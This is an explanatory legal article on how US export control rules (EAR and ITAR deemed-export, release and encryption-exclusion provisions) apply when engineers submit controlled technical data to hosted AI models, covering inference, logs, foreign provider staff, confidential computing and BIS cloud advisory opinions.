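# Deemed export rules and hosted AI models: controlled technical data, model weights and fine-tunes under US law

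## What counts as an export when information passes through a hosted model

The US federal government uses export control laws to decide which goods, software and technical information may go abroad, and to whom. A company that emails drawings of a turbine blade to a supplier in Germany exports those drawings. US law also counts it as an export to Germany if the company shows the drawings to a German engineer at its own plant in Ohio. Lawyers call this kind of disclosure within the United States a deemed export.

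Officials wrote these rules for paper documents, telephone calls and factory visits, and later adapted them to email and cloud storage. Engineers now also put technical information into hosted AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, which they use over a network while the model stays on the provider's servers. Whether an engineer who pastes a controlled drawing into such a model has exported it, and to which country, depends on a few definitions, most of which are older than the models.

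### Two sets of rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover "dual-use" items, meaning those with both civil and military uses, and some less sensitive military items. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover the weapons and related items on the US Munitions List. With few exceptions, whatever falls outside the ITAR falls under the EAR, as the State Department explained in the Federal Register's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2019).

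The EAR calls the information it controls "technology". DTSA's *Technology Definitions*, a page from the Defense Department's technology security office, reproduces the definition, which covers information needed to develop, produce, use, install, operate, maintain, repair or refurbish an item. Technology can take any form, including a blueprint, a formula, a design file or a spoken explanation.

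Most technology in this wide sense may go to most countries without a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reserves its stricter controls for the Commerce Control List, whose entries each have an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). For most entries, BIS controls only the technology "required" for the listed item, meaning the part peculiarly responsible for the item's reaching the controlled level of performance. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list is labeled EAR99. A drawing of an ordinary door hinge, for example, is EAR99 technology, and exporting it requires a license only in unusual cases, such as a sale to an embargoed country. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the technologies that tend to need a license for foreign nationals are dual-use technologies under national security, nuclear, missile, or chemical and biological controls.

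The ITAR's counterpart is "technical data", the information needed to design, develop, produce, assemble, operate, repair, test, maintain or modify a defense article. It excludes general scientific and engineering principles commonly taught in schools. The ITAR has no equivalent of EAR99, so an exporter of technical data needs a license or a specific exemption even when the recipient is in a closely allied country. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022) reorganized all of part 120, effective September 2022, and moved this definition to § 120.33. Section numbers in older guidance can mislead because § 120.50, which used to define "release", now defines "export", and the definition of "release" is now in § 120.56.

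The EAR and the ITAR also differ on services. The Bureau of Industry and Security stated in the preamble to its *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) that the EAR does not control services as such, apart from a few cases such as help with missiles or with chemical and biological weapons. The ITAR does control "defense services", which include helping a foreign person to design, make or use a defense article. This difference matters for hosted models because their providers sell a service.

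### Export, release and deemed export

Both regimes use the term "foreign person" in much the same sense. It covers anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee, as well as foreign governments and companies not organized in the United States. An engineer on a temporary work visa is a foreign person until she gets a green card.

The EAR has two main kinds of export for information. Section 734.13, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, covers an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner" and the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Section 120.50 of the ITAR covers the same two kinds for technical data. A transmission abroad is an export whether or not anybody at the far end reads it, but a release inside the United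 States requires that a foreign person learn something.

Under the EAR, a deemed export goes to the foreign person's country of most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Under the ITAR, it goes to every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, or holds permanent residency. For example, if an engineer was born a Chinese citizen, later became a Canadian one, and now works in Texas on a visa, her employer exports to Canada when it shows her technology controlled under the EAR, and may well need no license. If it shows her technical data controlled under the ITAR, it exports to both Canada and China, and the State Department's policy is to refuse licenses for China. The Commerce and State Departments rewrote their definitions in tandem in 2016, but the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms* harmonized the ITAR with the EAR only "to the extent appropriate",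 and the two still differ on citizenship.

Under § 734.15 of the EAR, technology or source code is "released" when a foreign person's inspection of an item, visual or otherwise, reveals it, or when someone exchanges it with a foreign person in speech or writing. BIS has amended this definition once since 2016. *Export Controls Evolving for Infosec Threats to Cloud, SaaS, IaaS, AI Platforms* (Todd, Chandler and MacCallum, 2024), an alert from the law firm Benesch, reports the amendment of September 18, 2023 and treats it as a clarification. The amendment added a cross-reference to § 734.19, which covers "access information" (passwords, decryption keys, network access codes and anything else that opens encrypted technology or software), and a note that "software" in that section means both source code and object code, the compiled form that machines run.

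Todd and colleagues describe knowingly transferring a password as a release. The regulation, worded slightly differently, requires an authorization for transferring the password comparable to the one needed for the technology behind it, if the person transferring it knows that an unauthorized release will result. The two ways a release can happen have not changed, and both were in force in the official text of August 2026. BIS amended part 734 again in November 2026, but the summary of that rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lists no change to "export" or "release".

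### Potential access

Much of the law on hosted models depends on what "reveals" means. In the 2016 preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that a foreign person with "theoretical or potential access" to technology has not received a release, because such access does not reveal the technology. A foreign system administrator who could open a folder of controlled drawings but never does has therefore not caused a deemed export. Similarly, a visitor who glimpses a machine has not necessarily learned how to build it.

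Three commenters worried that the regulation did not make this plain enough, and one of them wanted the text to distinguish actual from theoretical access. BIS declined, saying that its intent was already clear and that more words would only complicate the text. The point a compliance officer would most like to rely on is therefore stated explicitly only in the explanation BIS published with the rule. The verb in the regulation supports the same reading, but a company with a great deal at stake would prefer an explicit statement in the regulation itself.

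The ITAR definition in § 120.56 also uses the word "reveals", but potential access carries more legal risk under ITAR when passwords are involved. Under § 734.19 of the EAR, a person who provides access information needs authorization only if they have "knowledge" that an unauthorized release will result. Several commenters asked the State Department to adopt the same condition, and it refused in the 2019 Federal Register rule. An ITAR exporter must have authorization for a release before giving a foreign person any access information that can open technical data in unencrypted form. A company that issues a password without that authorization violates the rule even if the recipient never logs in.

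### Information open to the public

Neither regime controls information that the public can already get. Under § 734.7 of the EAR, unclassified technology is "published", and so outside the regulations, once it is available without restrictions on its further dissemination, for instance through a subscription open to anyone, a public library, an open conference or a website. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) heard objections to this breadth in 2016, including one commenter's complaint that posting on the internet was a "loophole" because the site might be obscure and the post might stay up only briefly. BIS kept its position that published technology is not subject to the EAR, and noted that other laws apply when someone other than the rightful owner posts it. The current text makes two exceptions, for certain encryption software and for files ready to load into a machine that will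 make a gun or its frame.

The ITAR equivalent is "public domain", defined in § 120.34, which lists channels such as bookstores, libraries, patents and open conferences. The State Department has been warier than BIS about people who put information into the public domain themselves. In 2015 it proposed that technical data should not count as public domain if someone had released it without government approval. Thirty commenters objected to this in the parallel BIS proceeding, even though the BIS proposal had no such clause. The department adopted other parts of its proposal in 2019 and left the rest for later rules.

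The EAR also excludes the results of fundamental research that the researchers are free to publish, the content of university catalog courses, and non-proprietary descriptions of systems. Under the ITAR, a "defense article" does not include basic marketing information or general system descriptions, according to Stony Brook University's definitions page. A student who asks a chatbot how a ramjet works has entered nothing controlled, but an engineer who pastes in the measured tolerances of a particular missile's inlet very probably has entered controlled information.

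### Liability without intent

Civil liability under these rules is strict, meaning the government generally need not prove that the exporter knew the information was controlled or the reader was foreign. Criminal liability requires a willful violation. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, sets the maximum civil penalty per violation at $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

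In the 2016 preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security says that someone who uses a password to transfer controlled technology without authorization is liable whether or not they knew the technology was controlled. The National Law Review interprets the ITAR the same way for anyone who uses access information to release unencrypted technical data abroad or to an unauthorized foreign person.

Strict liability does not make everyone in the chain liable, though. BIS gave the example of a hacker who breaks into a company's database. The hacker caused the release, and the company did not, unless it conspired with him or put the technology there knowing what he would do. The example is much less helpful when a provider's employee opens a customer's file in the ordinary course of a job, which is the more usual situation with a hosted model.

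### One prompt, from keyboard to answer

An engineer in Denver, a US citizen working for a US company, pastes a paragraph of ITAR technical data from a repair manual into a chat window and asks for a summary.

When a user submits technical data to a hosted model, her laptop encrypts the text and sends it to the provider's data center. If the provider is a US company and the data center is in Virginia, this transfer is not an export, since § 120.54 of the ITAR excludes transfers within the United States to a US person. If the provider routes her request to a data center in Ireland, she has exported the data even if no one in Ireland sees it, unless the transfer meets the conditions of the encryption exclusions, which allow properly encrypted unclassified data to be sent and stored abroad.

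In the data center, the provider's software decrypts the text, because in an ordinary commercial service the model cannot work on encrypted text. The encryption therefore protected the text only in transit. The software then splits the paragraph into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into numbers. It passes these to chips whose memory holds the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the trained model. The chips run the numbers through the model's layers and produce the answer one token at a time, feeding each new token back in to get the next. Throughout this process, called inference, the engineer's paragraph is in the machine's memory in readable form.

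A release of controlled data requires a foreign person who inspects the data or takes part in an exchange of it, and neither a chip nor a model is a person. If the provider is a US company and no human reads the data, the definition does not seem to be met. The answer is less clear for a provider organized abroad, even if its servers are in Virginia, because the company is itself a foreign person. One could argue that a prompt is a written exchange with that company, whether or not anyone reads it. One could also argue that if no employee sees the text, nobody has learned anything, which is the reasoning BIS applied to potential access. The wording of the definitions does not settle the question.

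The model is only one of the programs that handle the paragraph. Others may screen it for signs of misuse, count its tokens for billing, or log the prompt and the answer. Some providers keep logs for weeks and flagged conversations for longer, and some business customers negotiate for no retention. A log may be encrypted on disk, but the provider normally holds the key, and some of its staff or contractors can open the file to trace a fault or check a flagged conversation.

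If nobody opens the log, there is only potential access. If a reviewer in California who is an Indian citizen opens it and reads the paragraph, technical data has been revealed to a foreign person, which is a deemed export to India. The engineer in Denver cannot know which of these happened. The definitions also do not make it obvious whether she, her employer or the provider is the exporter. BIS has considered that question for cloud services in a series of advisory opinions.

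The answer then travels back, also encrypted, and the provider's software clears the working memory for other requests. Inference reads the weights without changing them, so no trace of the repair manual remains in the model unless the provider later uses the logged conversation for training. The weights also stay where they were, since the engineer receives a few hundred words and no part of the model.

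In this example, the input, the output and the model weights could each be the subject of an export, and they raise separate questions. The input is information the user already holds, and its legal status is settled before she submits it. The output is new text, which may contain controlled information that she never supplied and that nobody at the provider has read. The weights are a file. If they leave the provider's servers, by sale or theft, whether a license is needed depends first on whether a control list covers such a file.

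Access, the ability to send prompts to a running model and get answers back, fits the EAR's terms worst of all, because the customer receives a service and the EAR mostly does not regulate services. The rules on access information do not clearly apply. They cover passwords and keys that unlock encrypted technology or software, while an API key, the code that identifies a customer's program to the provider, unlocks neither the weights nor the source code. Since December 2024, BIS has also classified software license keys together with the software they allow a customer to use. An API key does let its holder use software, but the customer never receives that software, and § 734.19 does not address this case.

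## Sending a controlled drawing to a hosted model: the encryption exclusions

An engineer at a US company, herself a US citizen, uploads an unclassified drawing of a valve body to a hosted model and asks for a lighter design. Her employer may not send the drawing abroad without a license. Her connection to the provider is encrypted, and the provider's contract promises to encrypt stored files too. US law excludes properly encrypted data from the definition of an export, but the model needs the drawing in readable form to redesign it, so the provider has to decrypt it.

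The EAR and the ITAR each contain a version of this exclusion. BIS and the State Department proposed matching provisions on the same day in 2015. BIS published § 734.18(a)(5) of the EAR on June 3, 2016, and it took effect on September 1 of that year. The State Department left the provision out of its 2016 rule. It published § 120.54(a)(5) of the ITAR on December 26, 2019, effective March 25, 2020.

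Before these changes, neither regime distinguished a readable file from an encrypted one, so a company that backed up encrypted drawings to a server in Dublin was exporting them to Ireland. In its proposal (Federal Register, 2015), BIS reasoned that nobody can use encrypted information until they decrypt it, so sending it abroad poses no threat to national security. Under both exclusions, being able to access properly encrypted data also does not count as a release. According to Akin Gump's alert *DDTC Publishes ITAR Carve-Out for Encrypted Technical Data*, companies no longer had to keep such data on US servers, or have only US persons administer those servers, to comply with the ITAR.

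### What the exclusions require

Both exclusions cover "sending, taking, or storing" controlled information, but neither mentions processing it. The omission matters little for a backup service, which mainly stores the drawing, but a great deal for a hosted model, which has to process it.

The information must be unclassified. BIS explains in its FAQs that this means it is not classified under Executive Order 13526 or a comparable order. The engineer's drawing meets this condition.

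It must also be encrypted end to end, which causes most of the difficulty. Under both rules the data must stay encrypted all the way from the originator to the intended recipient, and nobody may give a third party the means of decryption. The originator and the recipient may be the same person, as when a company stores files for its own later use.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first proposed a stricter test, under which only the intended recipient could decrypt the data. Commenters objected that large organizations routinely encrypt and decrypt traffic several times, for example when an employee connects through a virtual private network. BIS agreed and let the sender and recipient each have a "security boundary", roughly their own protected network. A company may decrypt files inside its boundary to scan them for viruses and then encrypt them again. The boundary must lie within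 one country. BIS explained in its FAQs that a multinational could otherwise draw one boundary around all its offices and move readable data between countries inside it.

The ITAR exclusion also requires the intended recipient to be the originator, a US person in the United States, or someone allowed to have the data under a license or other approval (current text, eCFR, *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*). The EAR exclusion contains no equivalent sentence.

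The two rules also differ on how strong the encryption must be. Both accept cryptographic modules that comply with FIPS 140-2, a federal encryption standard, or its successors, provided the exporter also manages keys in line with guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For other methods, the EAR accepts "equally or more effective cryptographic means", and the exporter has to be sure that its method qualifies. The ITAR instead requires a strength comparable to at least 128 bits, the minimum for the common AES cipher. According to Crowell & Moring's *State Department Publishes Long Awaited Cloud Computing Rule*, the State Department declined to copy the EAR phrase because it thought the wording too loosely defined to ensure protection.

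Ordinary commercial encryption is often strong enough to meet either test, so encryption strength is unlikely to disqualify a hosted model. The exporter still has to keep up with changes to the standard. One commenter asked the State Department for a one-year grace period whenever NIST issues a new standard, and the department refused.

A commenter asked the State Department to accept "tokenization", a security technique that replaces pieces of a document with random stand-ins, which only the holder of a separate key can turn back into the original. The department refused because no NIST or comparable standard existed by which to judge it. BIS's FAQs, however, describe tokenization, done properly, as an effective security measure. Language models use a different kind of tokenization, in which software turns text into numbers by a fixed table that the provider holds, so the provider can read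 the notes on the engineer's drawing as easily after this step as before it.

Under the EAR, the exporter also may not intentionally store the data in a Country Group D:5 country (one under a US arms embargo, such as China). The ITAR's condition is broader and uses the equivalent list in § 126.1. The exporter may not intentionally store the data in a listed country or send it to a person there, and may not send it from one. Both rules originally named Russia separately, but the lists now include it and the current texts refer only to them. Data that merely passes through a listed country on the internet does not count as stored there. When a commenter raised the example of an email server in Russia, the State Department answered that a message may pause there in transit, but the server may not keep it long term, as email servers commonly do.

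### Keys and passwords

The ban on giving third parties the means of decryption works together with the rules on access information, such as keys, network codes and passwords. In 2015 BIS proposed to treat handing over a key as an export in itself. Commenters noted that companies often store and move keys separately from the data they open, and worried that each key would become a controlled item. BIS dropped the proposal and now ties the control on a key to the data it opens. Under the ITAR, too, giving a foreign person a key is not itself an export, but it is a violation if there is no authorization for the data the key opens. The law firm Thompson Hine reports that DDTC restated this rule in an FAQ two days after the ITAR exclusion took effect.

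A login to a company's account with an AI provider may well be access information of this kind. If the account keeps past conversations and the provider encrypts them in storage, anyone with the password can read whatever colleagues have uploaded. A manager who adds an Indian engineer on a work visa to a shared workspace may therefore have broken the ITAR at that moment, if the valve drawing is technical data and is in the history. The manager has more protection under the EAR because of its knowledge condition.

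Passwords also matter when the engineer travels, for example if she logs in from a hotel in Munich and opens the drawing on a US server. According to BIS's FAQs, properly secured remote access by a US national is not an export under the EAR. Under the ITAR, however, using a password abroad to make technical data readable is a release, even when a US person does it. The State Department added that an existing exemption, § 125.4(b)(9), permits most US persons to do this.

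Companies find the end-to-end encryption condition hard to meet. Ryan Heidorn, a compliance specialist at the technology firm Steel Root, told Export Compliance Daily in *Exporters Should Be Very Careful of Misusing New End-to-End Encryption Carveout* (2020) that true end-to-end encryption is "probably more difficult than you'd think". In his view, the exporter has to hold the decryption keys itself, even when it uses a commercial cloud service.

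Under the State Department's rule, if anyone other than the sender, a US person in the United States, or an authorized person decrypts the data, the data is treated as never having been end-to-end encrypted, and the original transmission was an export. The law firm DLA Piper took this to mean that a foreign hacker who later breaks the encryption can retroactively undo the exclusion (*Foreign ITAR Cloud Storage Now Permitted*, Open Legal Blog Archive, 2020). BIS is more forgiving under the EAR, where it treats the hacker, not the hacked company, as having caused the release.

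### Why inference does not fit

The engineer could have met every condition if she had encrypted the drawing, kept the key, and only stored the encrypted file with a cloud company. Inference is different because the provider's server decrypts what she sends.

Whether this breaks the end-to-end condition depends on who the "intended recipient" is. If it is the engineer, because only she is meant to use the drawing and the new design, then the provider is a third party that can decrypt the data, and the exclusion fails. If it is the provider, the condition is not broken, because the drawing stays encrypted from her laptop to the provider's network and the provider decrypts it inside its own boundary.

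The history of the definition supports the first answer. Covington's *State and Commerce Departments Propose Revisions of Key Export Control Definitions* (2015) quotes the 2015 proposal as naming internet, application and cloud service providers as examples of third parties. The final rules leave out that list, which gives a provider an argument. But BIS wrote in 2016 that the purpose had been to keep readable data away from outsiders "such as external service providers", and that the new wording described this intent more precisely. In the proposal, BIS had considered software sold as an online service, where a provider may decrypt a file many times before the recipient reads it, and had called that "an unacceptable risk". Its stated aim was that no foreign employee of a US cloud provider, and no foreign provider, should be able to access the readable text.

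The State Department turned down a request similar to the engineer's case. Several commenters wanted to let applications such as anti-virus software or a spell-checker process readable text on its way to the recipient. The department replied that the data must stay continuously encrypted whenever it is outside an authorized security boundary. A model that redesigns a valve does far more than a spell-checker, but it also needs readable data to work. A provider could argue that the commenters were asking about processing data on its way to someone else, whereas the engineer sends her request to the provider and wants an answer from it. The text allows that argument, but it is hard to reconcile with the agencies' reasons.

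For a US provider with US servers, the dispute hardly matters. If the provider is the intended recipient, the ITAR requires it to be a US person in the United States or to have authorization. But the ITAR has a separate exclusion for transfers within the United States to a US person, with or without encryption, and § 734.18(a)(2) of the EAR does the same for technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security added that the EAR exclusion applies "regardless of the means or route of the transmission". So the engineer does not need the encryption exclusion where the provider would clearly qualify as a recipient under the ITAR.

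### Failing the exclusion is not the same as exporting

The law does not require companies to meet the encryption conditions, although people in industry often speak as though it did. The exclusions take certain acts out of the definition of an export, and an act that fails the conditions is judged under the ordinary definition. When a commenter asked for a transition period, the State Department replied that nothing in the provision "places any new requirements on exporters," so companies that were not ready could carry on as before without using it.

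The engineer has therefore exported the drawing only if it left the United States or someone released it to a foreign person. If neither happened, sending it was not an export, even though the provider decrypted the file and held the key.

The tests also differ on whether the ability to read the drawing matters. Under the EAR, a foreign technician who could read the drawing but never does has not received a release. But BIS wrote that the encryption exclusion is available only if no third party "has the ability to access the data in clear text", so the technician's ability to read the drawing is enough to rule out the exclusion. An exporter who relies on the exclusion has to show that outsiders could not read the data. If the exporter keeps everything in the United States, the EAR requires only that no foreign person actually read it.

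### Servers abroad

Suppose the provider runs the engineer's request in Ireland, perhaps because its US data centers are busy or the customer never chose a region. Sending the drawing there is an export under both regimes unless the encryption exclusion applies.

The ITAR exclusion almost certainly does not apply. A provider operating in Ireland is not a US person in the United States, so it cannot be the intended recipient unless it has authorization. If the engineer is the intended recipient, the provider is a third party with the key, which the exclusion does not allow. Decrypting technical data outside the United States is also a release, even if a US person does it. The employer needs a license or an exemption for Ireland before the engineer sends the drawing.

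The EAR leaves slightly more room. BIS says in its FAQs that a US company is not exporting when it sends properly encrypted technology to its own employee in Britain, a US national, even if the technology would normally need a license. This is because the data was secure on the way and the person who opened it is not a foreign person. A US provider might try to extend that answer to servers it owns in Ireland, since the EAR exclusion does not say who the recipient must be. The comparison is weak because the employee works for the exporter and is not a third party, while an Irish data center may well belong to an Irish subsidiary, which is a foreign person. BIS does not address this case in the FAQs, but it does say there that sending data across a border without meeting the encryption standard is an export.

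The engineer's export may be lawful, because much EAR technology can go to Ireland without a license. Her position would be much worse if the same request ran in China, because the exclusion would not cover even a perfectly encrypted copy that she intentionally stored there.

The hard part for her employer is knowing where the server is, because users cannot see how a provider spreads requests among its data centers. Cloud customers asked the State Department for a partial safe harbor, under which a provider's contractual promise not to store data in Russia or a § 126.1 country would be enough. The department refused, saying that such a rule would not serve national security and that it would review possible violations case by case on all the facts. A clause that limits processing to US data centers is still worth having, because it makes an export less likely and shows that the employer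 took care, but it does not protect the employer if the provider breaks it. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* summarizes opinions in which BIS told cloud providers that they are not the exporters of their customers' data. An exporter therefore cannot assume that the provider will share the blame.

### Servers in the United States

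If a US provider keeps the whole request on US servers, the drawing has not left the country and sending it to the provider is not an export. The remaining risk is a release to a foreign person on the provider's staff.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has published an account of how one defense and aerospace customer handled ITAR data, including AI workloads, on AWS. The customer used only AWS's ordinary commercial regions in the United States and switched off features that could store data elsewhere. AWS says the operators of those regions are not necessarily US persons, so the customer needed to keep the data from them. It required encryption in storage and in transit, and used keys it controlled. AWS generates and uses those keys inside tamper-resistant hardware, and says that even its own operators cannot extract them.

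The remaining issue was inference. AWS acknowledges that most of its services briefly decrypt data in working memory to process it, and gives AI inference as an example. AWS says the customer "accepted this constraint" because of other protections. For instance, it says it designed some of its core computing services so that its operators have no technical means of reaching customer data.

This is a vendor's account of one unnamed customer's reading of the rules. AWS presents it as information only, one of its two authors manages export compliance for the company, and it cites no approval from the State Department. It also relies on the encryption exclusion more than it needs to. The exclusion does not cover processing, and brief decryption by a third party still counts as decryption. The customer's conclusion is stronger if it rests on the ordinary definitions, because the data stayed in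 the United States and no foreign person saw it.

On that view, the engineering behind a provider's claim of no operator access also matters legally. If no password opens the readable data, nobody can violate the ITAR by issuing one to a foreign technician, whereas a policy telling technicians not to look leaves that risk in place. The Commerce Department has addressed foreign support staff separately in its cloud opinions.

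The exclusion for domestic transfers does not cover a provider organized abroad, even if its servers are in Virginia. A regulator could treat the prompt as a written exchange with that company. It could also argue that the engineer transferred the drawing to the company when she uploaded it, even if nobody there read it. The EAR definition of a deemed export includes "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology to a foreign person, and BIS kept "otherwise transferring" in 2016 because it considered releases only a subset of transfers. The engineer's employer can avoid the question by running a model on its own machines in the United States, which keeps the drawing inside its security boundary. It then cannot use the strongest models, because their developers do not release the weights.

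### Sealed processors

Confidential computing aims to prevent the provider from reading the data during processing. A paper on the subject from Anthropic quotes an industry definition of it as protecting data in use by computing inside a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". This environment is a sealed region of a processor whose memory the chip encrypts, so the machine's owner sees only scrambled data from outside. "Attested" means that the chip signs a statement of exactly which software is running in the region. The engineer's software checks this statement before sending the drawing, which is encrypted so that only the sealed region can decrypt it. The region decrypts the drawing, runs the model, and encrypts the new design before it leaves.

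Homomorphic encryption would fit the exclusions better if it were practical, because it lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting it, so the provider would never hold readable text. But the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a think tank, describes it as suited to limited forms of mathematical comparison between datasets, whereas a sealed region can run general-purpose programs. A large language model needs general-purpose computing on a very large scale.

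Neither BIS nor DDTC appears to have published a view on whether confidential computing satisfies the encryption exclusions, and there appears to be no published law-firm analysis. NIST has drafted a report on using confidential computing to protect AI workloads in the cloud. The report concerns security, not export law, but it could matter indirectly because both exclusions refer exporters to current NIST guidance on key management and related controls. For now, an exporter would have to argue from the rules' text and preambles.

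If the Irish server has a sealed processor, the exporter has a serious argument that the EAR's encryption exclusion applies. BIS's purpose was to keep third parties from reading the data, and here none can read the drawing. BIS also wrote that a transmission between two parts of a cloud system in different countries could qualify if the data was encrypted before it crossed a border. The engineer's employer could argue that the sealed region is its own security boundary in Ireland, that it is both originator and recipient, and that nobody else holds the key.

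BIS could answer that the provider owns the machine, and that a boundary inside someone else's computer stretches the idea of a company's own protected network. It could also ask who verifies that the environment is sealed. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the organization supplying the sealed environment often also runs the attestation service that verifies it, so the engineer may be relying on the provider's own assurance that it cannot see the drawing.

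The argument is much weaker under ITAR, whose definition of release does not require anyone to read the data. The definition covers using access information to put technical data into unencrypted form outside the United States, and decrypting the drawing in a sealed processor in Ireland fits those words. The State Department likewise says in its preamble that data must stay encrypted while abroad until an authorized recipient decrypts it. If an attacker later defeated the seal, the department's position on failed encryption would make the original transmission an export as well.

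Confidential computing is most useful to an exporter whose data never leaves the United States. The exporter then does not need the encryption exclusion, but foreign members of the provider's staff might still be able to read the drawing. The sealed processor prevents this only while the drawing stays sealed. If the provider also copies requests to a log for abuse monitoring, staff may be able to read the drawing there. Separately, the new design that the model returns may itself be controlled information, and according to Just Security, neither agency has given authoritative guidance on what models produce.

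## Foreign staff at the cloud provider: the Commerce Department's opinions and Microsoft's escorted engineers

An export can happen when a foreign member of a US provider's staff reads an engineer's data, even if the data stays on the provider's servers in the United States. BIS dealt with parts of this problem between 2009 and 2014 in three advisory opinions, which are letters in which it explains how the EAR applies to facts a company has described. All three concern ordinary cloud computing, and BIS wrote them years before anyone sold access to a large language model.

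### 2009: who exports the customer's data

In October 2008 a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about services that let customers store data or run programs on someone else's machines. The company said the provider could not see which applications customers ran. BIS (2009) replied the following January.

BIS treated computing capacity as a service. A provider that rents it out ships no commodity, software or technology to the customer, so the EAR does not apply to the service itself. The provider does export if it sends non-public software, or its own non-public manuals or advice on using the system, to a foreign customer.

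The company also asked whether the provider was the "exporter" of data that customers produced on its machines. The EAR defined the exporter as the person in the United States who, as a "principal party in interest", had the authority to control the sending of items abroad. A principal party in interest is one that gets the primary benefit of the transaction. BIS reasoned that a customer who takes its own results out of the cloud gets that benefit, so the provider is not the exporter unless it acts as the foreign customer's agent.

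BIS was considering a customer abroad, and added that this customer could not be the exporter either, because an exporter has to be in the United States. On those facts there seems to be no exporter. Nixon Peabody's *The Export Control Implications of Cloud Computing* (2011) considers a more common case, in which a US company puts licensable technical data on a US provider's cloud and someone in India downloads it. The law firm concluded that the government would probably hold the US company responsible, because it benefits from the cloud service. An employer whose engineer pastes a drawing into a hosted model is in much the same position.

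BIS told the company that a provider need not ask customers their nationality, again because the EAR does not cover the service. But it added that under § 744.6, a US person needed a license to provide even an uncontrolled service if they knew it would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that it would. This rarely affects a company that rents out servers and cannot see what runs on them. It matters more to an AI provider, whose software may scan conversations for signs of misuse. If the software flags a series of questions about missile guidance from a user in one of those countries, the provider may have the knowledge that triggers the license requirement.

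### 2011: foreign administrators

The next opinion, dated January 11, 2011, appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Advisory Opinions* list as "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports". A provider asked whether it needed deemed export licenses for its own foreign IT administrators, who had access to customers' controlled technology. BIS said it did not, because the provider was not an exporter and so made no deemed export if a foreign network administrator "monitored or screened" technology that users had put on the system. The opinion protects the provider even when the administrator looks at the data, which goes further than BIS's 2016 statement that potential access alone is not a release.

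Clif Burns, an export lawyer, criticized the reasoning within a month in Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011). He argued that a company can make a deemed export, by opening controlled technology to its foreign staff, without being an exporter in the ordinary sense, which is why the law uses the word "deemed". The objection is a good one, because the definition BIS relied on in 2009 describes a person who controls the sending of items out of the United States, and in a deemed export nothing leaves the country.

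Burns also complained that BIS had left out the customer. If neither the provider nor its administrator is an exporter, only the customer could be one. In *Clicking the "Export" Button*, a student note in a law review, Schoorl (2012) thought it likely that customers would have to make sure no foreign nationals worked for their provider. Few customers could do that, and Schoorl pointed out that smaller ones lack the bargaining power to negotiate special terms.

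When Schoorl wrote, lawyers commonly assumed that a foreign employee's ability to open a file could be a deemed export even if he never opened it. BIS's 2016 statement on potential access removed much of that worry under the EAR. The customer is now exposed mainly when an administrator reads the file.

Schoorl proposed a new license exception for cloud storage that would have made the server's location irrelevant. In 2016 BIS instead adopted the encryption exclusions, which depend on the provider being unable to read the data.

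### 2014: software that stays on the server

By 2014 some companies were offering "cloud-based storefronts", where customers used the whole application on the seller's server instead of downloading it. A company asked BIS whether the 2009 reasoning applied to these storefronts, and whether certain foreign governments would need a license to use restricted encryption software through them.

In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that no software is exported when a foreign user sends data to a US server, which processes it and returns the results. BIS therefore saw no basis for requiring a license, even for government users. It added that "there may be export of technology in this context", but did not explain what it meant.

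A hosted model fits this description closely. A user in Brazil sends a prompt to a server in Virginia and gets text back, while the model and the software that runs it stay in Virginia. On BIS's 2014 reasoning, the user has received no software. The text may still contain controlled technology, and sending that to Brazil would be an export. The National Law Review adds that some cloud services load software into the memory of the user's computer to run faster, perhaps without the user's knowledge. That software has been exported even if the rest of the service has not.

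The government departed from the reasoning of these opinions in June 2026, in its orders on Anthropic's models.

### How far the opinions reach

Each opinion is based on the facts as one company described them. BIS ended the 2009 letter by warning that any deviation from those facts might change the company's obligations. According to Latham & Watkins, the opinions also focus on providers and were never meant to be a complete set of rules for cloud computing.

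A hosted model differs from the 2009 case in ways that could matter. The company in that case told BIS that the provider could not see what its customers were running. An AI provider chooses and runs the model itself, has the prompt in readable form, and often screens it. BIS also gave weight to the fact that the customer got the primary benefit. A customer who asks for a lighter valve still does, but that argument is less convincing if the provider keeps the conversation and trains its next model on it, since the provider then benefits too.

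The 2011 opinion covers "user-generated technology", which plainly includes a drawing that an engineer uploads but less clearly includes a new design that the model produces. A provider could rely on the 2009 opinion for the new design, because BIS applied its reasoning to data resulting from the use of the provider's machines as well as to stored data. But in the situation that opinion addressed, the customer had chosen the program that produced the result.

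The ITAR has no equivalent of these opinions. Nixon Peabody wrote in 2011 that DDTC had given no formal guidance on cloud computing. Based on informal discussions with DDTC, the firm expected the agency to scrutinize even the uploading of technical data. In 2013 Davis Wright Tremaine, another law firm, still found only BIS's two opinions. The State Department's later encryption rule helps companies that keep their data unreadable, but it gives providers no assurance about foreign staff who can read the data.

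A provider that handles technical data therefore cannot argue that BIS has already excused it. The ITAR's password rule also applies to providers, so a US provider may break it by giving a Canadian technician the password to a log that contains missile drawings, even if the provider did not know the drawings were there.

Some practitioners go further. Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *Decoding the Export Controls of Cloud Computing* says that a foreign person's mere ability to access ITAR data "presumes an export". The current definition does not generally support that, because a release has to reveal the data. Under the password rule, though, the practical result is often close to it, because a technician who can open a file usually has a password that somebody gave him.

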